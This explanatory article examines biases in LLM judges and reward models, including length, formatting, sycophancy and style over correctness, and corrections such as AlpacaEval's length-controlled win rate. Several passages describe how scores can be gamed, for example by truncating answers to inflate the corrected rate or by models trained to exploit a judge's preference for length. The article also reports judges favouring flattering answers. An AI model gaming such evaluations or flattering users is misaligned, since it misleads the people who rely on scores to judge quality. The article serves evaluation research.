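The corrected score estimates how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Like Arena's style control, it uses a regression, but one that predicts the judge's choices instead of people's votes. For a model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$,

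$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(M + L + I)}}$$

where

$$M = \theta_m - \theta_b, \quad L = \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{s}\right), \quad I = (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The model term, $M$, measures how much better the model is than the baseline overall. The instruction term, $I$, accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty affects each model.

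To compute the length term, $L$, AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences, and applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. $L$ is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows. The coefficient $\phi$ determines how much length helps. AlpacaEval estimates it separately for each model, whereas Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models.

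AlpacaEval corrects the win rate by setting $L$ to zero for every instruction and averaging the new probabilities. In the invented example below, $M$ is −0.4 and $\phi$ is 0.8.

| Length difference | $L$ | $I$ | Predicted win rate | With $L = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation longer | 0.61 | 0.1 | 58% | 43% |
| 2 standard deviations longer | 0.77 | −0.2 | 54% | 35% |
| Half a standard deviation shorter | −0.37 | 0.5 | 43% | 52% |

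For the first instruction, the three terms add up to 0.31, which gives a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, they add up to −0.3, which gives 43%. Removing the length term lowers the average win rate over the three instructions from 52% to 43%. It raises the third answer's chance of winning because that answer was shorter than the baseline's.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. Dividing the win rate by length wouldn't preserve these properties.

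### Does it stop padding from paying?

To test how easily length could raise a score, the researchers ran models with their usual prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and with one for as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent for four of the six models. The dates distinguish two versions of GPT-4, and the November version is also the baseline.

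| Model | Win rate | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
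| Mixtral 8x7B | corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could move Claude 2.1 from just below the June version of GPT-4 to well above it. Afterwards, the same sentence only brought Claude level with GPT-4. Across all six models, the standard deviation of win rates between the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10% of the average win rate.

The correction removed nearly all the variation for Mixtral but much less for Claude. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that has to be as brief as possible will leave out useful things. The experiment can't separate this loss of content from any length bias the regression missed.

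The correction also created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short answers' length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes results to the model first and to length second. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

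### Agreement with Arena

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Arena's. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. (AlpacaEval's documentation sometimes gives the starting value as 0.93.) With 38 models, a model's places in the two rankings typically differ by about four at a correlation of 0.94 and by about two at 0.98. The improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

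Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, gained the most. Snorkel's preference-trained version of the small open model Mistral, which gave the best of 16 attempts at each answer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and overtook it. The open models that lost the most places had been through RLHF, which fits the researchers' suspicion that some developers had exploited the judge's bias toward length, deliberately or not.

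But Arena's voters like length too. At the time, Arena had no style control, so its ranking included any votes that models had won by writing more. If AlpacaEval is supposed to predict those votes, it should keep as much preference for length as the voters have, and if it is supposed to ignore length, it shouldn't be checked against an uncorrected human ranking. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and concede that internet users may attend to surface features. The higher correlation is good evidence that the raw scores had rewarded length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores measure quality apart from length.

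### Models that always write at length

To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs both long and short answers from each model, a requirement statisticians call positivity. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model meets this requirement.

Suppose every answer from a model is at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh is then almost exactly 1 for every instruction, so $L$ is a constant, just like $M$. If the two add up to 0.4, the regression could fit the judge's choices equally well with $M$ at −0.4 and $L$ at 0.8, which gives a corrected win rate of 40%, or with $M$ at 0.4 and $L$ at zero, which gives 60% (leaving out the instruction term). The penalty on $\phi$ pushes the regression towards the higher figure. The corrected win rate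 of a model that is always verbose could therefore still include much of the advantage it gets from length.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. They trained Llama 3 8B in several ways and tested the resulting models on both AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. Fine-tuning on answers by GPT-4 Turbo made responses 1,883 characters longer on average and raised the corrected AlpacaEval score by 7.0 points. Another method added only 520 characters and raised the score by 5.1 points. On the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, the second method did better, with a best gain of 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 for fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

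They present this as a possibility and didn't test whether the verbose model ever wrote short answers. They suggest explicitly asking such models for shorter or longer answers, so that the regression has answers of varied length to fit. The disagreement was much smaller on the August version of MixEval-Hard, where the gains were 5.1 and 6.0 points. The two benchmarks also measure different things, since a model's practical advice can improve without its factual knowledge improving.

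### AlpacaEval in 2026

The official leaderboard is no longer updated. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, dates the last update to 27 December 2024. OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-4 Turbo that serves as judge and baseline. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make, puts the withdrawal on that date, but a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* mentions a later OpenAI list with the date 23 October.

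Researchers still use the 805 instructions to compare training methods, mostly on small open models such as Llama 3 8B. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) both use the corrected win rate as their main measure. Choosing the corrected win rate over the raw one can change which method comes out ahead. In results collected in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO and a variant called SimPO had nearly the same raw win rate, 47.5% and 47.4%. SimPO's answers were about 7% shorter, and after correction its win rate was 51.9%, compared with 48.2% for DPO.

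Papers that report "AlpacaEval" scores may no longer have run the same test. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge but keeps GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each model with its own untrained version and reports only raw win rates, with no correction for length. It instructs the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, not to prefer an answer just because it is longer. That may help, but readers can't tell from the win rate alone whether the judge followed the instruction.

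*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which uses GPT-4o, warns that its scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard or in other papers, and that Dubois and colleagues established the 0.98 correlation only for the original judge and baseline. It also reports a standard error of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates. AlpacaEval reports a much smaller error for the corrected rate, at most 0.26 in that study, but this describes how well the regression fits and omits the uncertainty from having only 805 instructions. Researchers who relied on it could mistake a chance difference of one point for a real improvement.

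A gain on AlpacaEval may not carry over to another LLM judge, either. *LSC-DPO* retested older preference-trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with harder prompts, using updated judging settings. All of them scored below the model they had started from before preference training, though they had beaten it on AlpacaEval. The paper responded by using AlpacaEval as one of its main tests, which doesn't explain why the two benchmarks disagree.

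### Wrong answers that read well

A judge corrected for length can still reward other features of style over accuracy. In 2023, Wu and Aji tested this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. For a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, and the one with bad grammar gave sound advice in sentences such as "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

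The judges were 377 American crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Claude 1. Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings. Converting the ratings back into expected win rates gives the share of comparisons in which each judge would pick the less accurate answer.

| Inaccurate answer against accurate one | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
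|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several minor errors, against correct but half as long | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Several major errors, against correct but half as long | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Several major errors, against correct with bad grammar | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

Whether the models look biased depends on which people they are compared with. Both models chose the longer answer with minor errors somewhat more often than crowdworkers and much more often than experts. When the errors were major, GPT-4 rejected the long answer more reliably than either group of people. Bad grammar had the most striking effect. GPT-4 would prefer fluently written advice to drink ten cups of coffee over good advice in broken English about 63% of the time, compared with only 22% for experts.

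The experts' figures are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, about 33 for each type of answer. The LLM judges may have preferred longer answers partly because their instructions asked them to consider the level of detail, and a 50-word answer has less of it. This doesn't explain the results for grammar, because both answers in that comparison were about 100 words long. In its explanations, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the errors in a long answer but still favoured it over a short correct one.

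### What a judge's verdict follows

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an LLM judge compares answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. For eight leading models, its scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena's, but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have known answers. Arena's scores correlated with those tests at 0.65 and 0.68. The judge's scores thus seemed to agree less with the tests than the voters' did, though eight models are too few to be sure.

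Training a model to score well with a judge can also raise that score much more than its scores on other tests. After Feuer and colleagues applied DPO to a version of Llama 3 8B, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its average scores rose less on tests of safety (43.9 to 48.9) and instruction following (36.6 to 38.5), and its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

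To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked them to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall score. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The researchers conclude that the judges implicitly give most weight to style and completeness.

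The correlations don't support a claim that strong. The same judge produced the ratings and the verdict, so it may have picked a winner first and then rated that answer highly for style. "Style" is also the vaguest of the five criteria, and a judge could easily treat it as overall quality. The correlation for correctness is high too, and since good models tend to do well on several criteria, comparing their scores can't show which criterion decided the verdict. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative, because it suggests that brevity barely helped a model win.

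In a better test, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of their highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer, for instance from "always" to "never", reduced the model's score by 13%. Making the wording repetitive and plain reduced it by 8%, and compressing the answers as much as possible reduced it by 63%. Rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. A score of 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm.

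The judge was clearly lenient about the factual errors. But sarcasm is a larger alteration than one wrong fact, because it affects every sentence of a long answer. Extreme compression may also have removed useful explanation, although GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep every factual claim when it rewrote the answers. Feuer and colleagues argue that a wrong answer is a worse failing than a sarcastic one, and many readers would agree in principle. But if shown the same pairs, those readers might also miss the wrong fact and reject the sarcastic answer, and the researchers didn't ask any.

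## Changing one feature at a time: tests with rewritten answers

Feuer and colleagues tested how an LLM judge reacted when answers were made sarcastic or given a factual error, but they didn't test how readers reacted. Bharadwaj and colleagues had reward models, LLM judges and people choose between counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer, rewritten to differ in a single style feature. The length corrections of Arena and AlpacaEval use ordinary answers, where the longer one is often also more thorough, a problem that counterfactual pairs avoid.

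### Making the pairs

GPT-4o first wrote an ordinary answer to each question, then two rewritten versions of it, one with more of the feature and one with less.

| Feature | Altered version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | longer, with nothing else changed | shorter, with nothing else changed |
| Structure | more structured, for example as a list | ordinary prose |
| Jargon | technical terms for an expert audience | simple words for a general one |
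| Sycophancy | agrees with the user and mirrors their language | no such language |
| Vagueness | touches on many aspects without detail | explains the most relevant aspect in depth |

For length, structure and jargon, the researchers used 100 single-sentence questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they needed questions that expressed an opinion, so they generated ones such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where they considered a vague answer clearly worse.

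The method, called RATE, uses a second rewrite to cancel unintended changes made by the first. A model that adds jargon to an answer may also repair a clumsy sentence or drop a caveat. If the researchers had compared the result with the original answer, they would have counted these changes as effects of jargon. They therefore had GPT-4o take the jargon out again and compared the two rewritten versions, both of which it had polished. The cancellation isn't perfect, because the version without jargon was rewritten twice and the version with jargon only once. The second rewrite also can't help when the feature is partly a matter of content. For example, an overview of eight aspects and an explanation of one contain different information, however carefully a model rewrites them.

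Three Prolific participants judged each pair for every feature except vagueness, and they could declare a tie. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They had already decided that a preference for vague answers was a flaw, which makes them a poor stand-in for ordinary readers.

The models were four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

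### Two measures of disagreement

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the altered version. The miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differed from that of the human majority. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model chose the altered version of pair $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

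A model with people's taste should have about the same skew rate as they do, but an equal skew rate doesn't show that the model agrees with them. Suppose people choose the longer version in the first 50 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 50, while a model does the reverse. Both have a skew rate of 50%, even though they disagree about every pair.

A low miscalibration rate can also be misleading. If a model chooses the altered version at rate $a$, people choose it at rate $b$, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on a share $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$ of the pairs. When both rates are 90%, they disagree on only 18% of pairs, even though the model's choices don't help predict which pairs are the ones where people choose the other version.

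### What the models and the people chose

The table compares the reward models with people. The column for unrelated choices applies the formula above to the two skew rates.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration if choices were unrelated | Actual miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 19% | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 53% | under 44% |
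| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 49% | over 50% |

The miscalibration rate was above 50% for vagueness and 40.6% for sycophancy. The paper's text gives no exact rate for length, but the average over the five features was 39.4%, so the rate for length can be at most 44%.

The reward models agreed with people most often on structure, mainly because both nearly always chose the structured version. On jargon, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. The models chose the simple version in about half the pairs, while people chose it in four out of five.

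Arena's voters and AlpacaEval's crowdworkers tended to choose longer answers, yet these participants chose the longer version only a third of the time. This is probably because GPT-4o was instructed only to add length, so the longer version offered little except more to read. If so, much of the apparent preference for length in the earlier results was a preference for what the extra words contained. Having to justify their choices in writing may also have made the participants less patient with padding than casual voters.

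LLM judges and reward models differed most on sycophancy. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, people chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people. A developer who checked only the reward model would therefore miss a bias that an LLM judge could introduce.

No model could be expected to reach the miscalibration rate of zero that Bharadwaj and colleagues call ideal, because the people disagreed with each other. On length, only 71.9% of votes matched the majority, even though each vote counted toward that majority. All three voters agreed on about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. A fourth participant would probably have disagreed with the majority on well over a quarter of the length pairs, so a fair test would compare the model's rate with that person's. This disagreement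 affects the skew rates less, but with about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human figures could still be off by up to ten points.

### Were the models copying their training data?

In the Skywork data, when only one of two answers had lists or jargon, annotators chose that answer more often than not. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn such imbalances into stronger preferences. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, based on average correlations of +0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people. That compares only the sizes of the correlations. Their signs are opposite, so on average the model leaned towards these features and people leaned slightly away from them.

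The figures for jargon don't fit the idea of amplification well. The reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, less often than the annotators had in the training data (54.4%). They look biased because the Prolific participants chose it only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come from a writer who knows the subject, but in the rewritten pairs GPT-4o added them to an answer that was equally good without them. The models may have learned a cue that worked in training and then applied it where it no longer indicated a better answer. The researchers suggest that the difference also arises because people notice a feature more when it is the only thing that varies.

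### Teaching a reward model to discount a feature

To correct the reward models, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs to the training data. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, then asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that annotators had rejected. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per feature.

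Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between models' and people's skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
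| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance, and the vagueness result depends on the researchers' own judgments. For length, the models' skew fell by 15.2 points, which brought it much closer to people's, but their miscalibration barely changed. Both measures matter here because the retrained models chose the longer version less often but didn't get much better at telling when people wanted it.

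The method can't target the human rate, because every added example counts against the feature. For structure, where the models already matched people, it pushed their skew about ten points too low. GPT-4o also produced both the training examples and the test pairs from the same kind of instructions, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to recognise how GPT-4o adds jargon. That wouldn't help with jargon from other writers.

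### Do people like Markdown as much as judges do?

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked structure about as much as reward models did, but *Judging the Judges* reports a large gap between people and most LLM judges on a similar question. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. Five judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for whichever answer came first couldn't affect the result.

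Two people, including the researcher who ran the study, chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. The table shows what they and the judges chose, in percent.

| Reader or judge | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 3 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 40 | 7 |

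Four of the five judges chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Llama had the smallest of these gaps, but its size depends on how ties are treated. Llama chose prose in only one of 30 pairs, and if its ties were excluded, it would have chosen Markdown 96% of the time, about the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The human figure is much less secure than the judges' figures. One person chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs, when tossing coins would have given 50%. The study puts the margin of error at 13 points either way. Even at the top of that range, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 27 points above the people. But the margin treats the 60 verdicts as independent and doesn't allow for the choice of these two people, one of whom knew what the study was meant to test. (A third volunteer chose "Response 1" every time,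 and the researcher left those answers out.)

Both studies found models that strongly favoured formatting, so the disagreement is mostly about people. Several differences in method could explain it:

- **Majority votes.** Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the majority of three voters, which exaggerates any leaning. If each participant had chosen the structured version 80% of the time, the majority would have chosen it in about 90% of pairs. That still leaves a wide gap between 80% and 57%.
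- **The rewriting.** An instruction to make an answer more structured lets the rewriter reorganise it, and a better order of points is an improvement in itself. The Markdown pairs were supposed to have identical content.
- **The instructions.** The Prolific participants had been told to pay close attention to formatting. The two annotators simply chose the version they would prefer to read and use.
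- **The questions.** A fifth of the Markdown study's 50 questions asked for creative writing, where headings and bullet points seldom help.

The judges' preference for Markdown varied with the type of question. Subtracting the share of prose choices from the share of Markdown choices gives a score from −1 to 1. For mathematics, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 1, choosing Markdown every time. For creative writing, Claude scored 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.25 and GPT-4o −0.45. *Judging the Judges* acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real advantage of Markdown in technical answers. With 30 pairs and two people, it couldn't test whether people's preferences also vary by type of question. Arena's votes don't resolve this either, because they showed only small effects for headers, bold type and lists once length was held equal, and the answers compared also differed in content.

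### Which corrections worked

*Judging the Judges* also compared nine ways of running a judge to see which brought its verdicts closer to people's, using 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark that includes human preferences. In the most successful method, the judge scored each answer on a list of criteria and reasoned step by step before deciding. It judged each pair a second time with the answers in reverse order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

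The table gives the results for two judges. Markdown scores run from −1 to 1, as above.

| Method | Claude: agreement with people | Claude: Markdown score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: agreement with people | Gemini 2.5 Pro: Markdown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 58.0% | 0.68 | 66.0% | 0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | 0.49 | 66.2% | 0.60 |
| Combined method | 69.5% | 0.73 | 65.5% | 0.74 |

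The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points but slightly increased its preference for Markdown. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for Markdown most, but it made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less biased about style, presumably because most MT-Bench comparisons depend on something other than formatting.

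The combined method also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 63.5% to 71.0%) and Llama (from 65.0% to 69.5%), though Llama's gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the benefit may come from the two models calling more ties. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons a tie, while Flash and Llama did so only 4% of the time with the simple prompt. The combined method raised this to 16% for Flash and 20% for Llama.

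The LLMBar test pairs a clearly better answer with one that is superficially appealing, so a tie is always wrong. The combined method reduced Llama's accuracy on this test from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

No method reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge. GPT-4o was initially almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version, but with the combined method both preferred the longer one (0.28 and 0.14, respectively). The study recommends removing formatting before a judge sees the answers, or telling the judge to ignore it, but doesn't report testing either.

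### When the better-looking answer is worse

In the pairs so far, both versions were meant to be equally good. A judge that prefers bullet points in such a pair does little harm if it still picks the right answer when the other is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used JudgeBiasBench to test whether judges do this. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of bias, including length, formatting ("beauty"), flattery, a confident tone and false citations.

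The test began with pairs of answers in which human annotators had preferred one. For the stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature being tested from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the better answer was still better. This check eliminated about 40% of the pairs for length and formatting, partly because some rewrites had improved the worse answer. In one such pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the rewriter turned the weaker reply into a useful guide to debating.

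Their measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong, the rate is 25%. The table gives this percentage for some of the 18 judges. The last two listed are reward models.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
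| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2) | 22.2 | 46.8 | 13.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the three judges that chose sycophantic answers at least three-quarters of the time in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. In this test, flattery overturned only 8.1% of its correct verdicts. The two tests used different texts, but the contrast suggests flattery sways the judge mostly when it has no better reason to prefer one answer.

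The older Skywork model showed the opposite pattern for formatting. It was one of the four reward models that, as a group, matched people on structure, but in this test formatting overturned almost half of its correct verdicts. Evidently, a model can match people's preferences between equally good answers and still choose a worse answer because it looks better.

It is unknown whether people would resist the formatting any better. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the test pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. Because they were told to ignore the added feature, their answers show only that the pairs were sound, not how readers would have chosen.

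Some of the verdicts also changed through ordinary inconsistency. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so it clearly became less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues then retrained judges with extra examples of attractive but faulty answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. In a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of overturned verdicts fell from 33.3% with ordinary training to 12.2%. Its accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 56.9% to 80.5%, above the 75.5% it achieved on the unaltered ones. The added feature should at best make no difference, so the model may have learned to treat headings or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. That would raise its score on JudgeBiasBench,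 where these features are always added to the worse answer.

An older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), guards against this shortcut by presenting correct and subtly wrong answers in both plain and elaborate styles and testing reward models on every combination. When it was released, even leading reward models scored slightly below chance when only the wrong answer was elaborate. The retrained Qwen reward model scored 71.3% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. Its score would probably have fallen if it had merely swapped one bias for its opposite, so the retraining seems to have helped, though much less than the gain on JudgeBiasBench implies. An LLM judge retrained in a similar way scored 59.3% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 61.8% without the extra examples.

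### Length bias depends on the judge and on the readers

Neither these studies nor research on ordinary answers supports the idea of a single length bias that all judges share. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with four LLM judges on answers to scientific questions. It used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers had voted, and 169 from ResearchQA, where the annotators were 31 doctoral-level experts.

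They used a regression to estimate, in percentage points, how much an answer's chance of winning changed when its length advantage grew by one standard deviation. The regression also included citations and the amount of unique content.

| Reader or judge | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
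| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 (not significant) | not significant |

Three of the judges favoured longer answers in both collections. Skywork-Critic, the only one with special training as a judge, didn't. Llama's result was nearly the same in both, but it favoured length more than the experts did on SciArena and less than they did on ResearchQA. If stylistic bias is defined relative to a human baseline, Llama is therefore biased towards long answers on SciArena and towards short ones on ResearchQA.

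The ResearchQA baseline may reflect more than a preference for length. All its answers came from two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the longer answer may often have come from whichever model the experts preferred for other reasons. The SciArena regression could control for differences between its 23 models. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so they can't show what a judge would do if someone lengthened the same answer. The rewritten pairs in *Judging the Judges* gave results in the same direction, at least for Llama.

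Telling the judges to ignore length had almost no effect. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction to the SciArena prompt, 97% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. The result is discouraging for researchers who rely on such an instruction instead of a statistical correction, although other judges may follow the instruction better.

A judge without a length bias can still have other biases. Skywork-Critic strongly penalized answers with many citations, which lost 12.8 points for each standard deviation increase in citations, compared with 3.5 points when the experts judged.

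The researchers also altered the reference lists in ResearchQA while leaving the answers unchanged. All four judges chose the altered answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 points, when it had wrong publication years or shuffled words in the titles. But they penalised wrong past years more than future years, and they hardly reacted when links led to the wrong papers. The judges could go only by how the references looked, because they couldn't open the sources as the experts who voted on the original answers could.

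## Expert and general readers disagree about AI fiction

Hou and colleagues used experts as their human baseline, while Bharadwaj and colleagues relied mostly on people recruited online. The two groups read different texts, so comparing the studies can't show whether experts and general readers have different tastes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both kinds of reader judge the same pairs of literary excerpts. Experts mostly preferred the human writing to what models produced from a prompt, while general readers slightly preferred the models' writing.

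### Imitating fifty authors

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 established authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author. They earned $75 for each excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, which contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the passage to recreate.

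This produced 150 pairs, each with one excerpt by a person and one by a model. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, and none judged a pair that included their own work. Nineteen general readers, from a group of 516 college graduates in the United States and the United Kingdom, also judged each pair. For writing quality, judges chose the better-written excerpt. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. They couldn't declare a tie and weren't told which excerpts came from a model. The study collected 10,920 judgments, including those from a later round on fine-tuned models.

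### What the odds ratios mean

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. A ratio above 1 means readers preferred the models' writing, a ratio below 1 means they preferred people's writing, and a ratio of 1 means they had no preference.

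The ratios look more extreme than the preferences behind them, because the regression includes every judgment twice, once for each excerpt. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, they choose the human one with probability $1 - p$, and

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A model that is chosen 75% of the time therefore gets a ratio of 9, not 3. The table gives the results for the three prompted models together, with the average share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

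| Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Fidelity | 0.16 | 29% |
| Experts | Quality | 0.13 | 27% |
| General readers | Fidelity | 1.06 | 51% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% |

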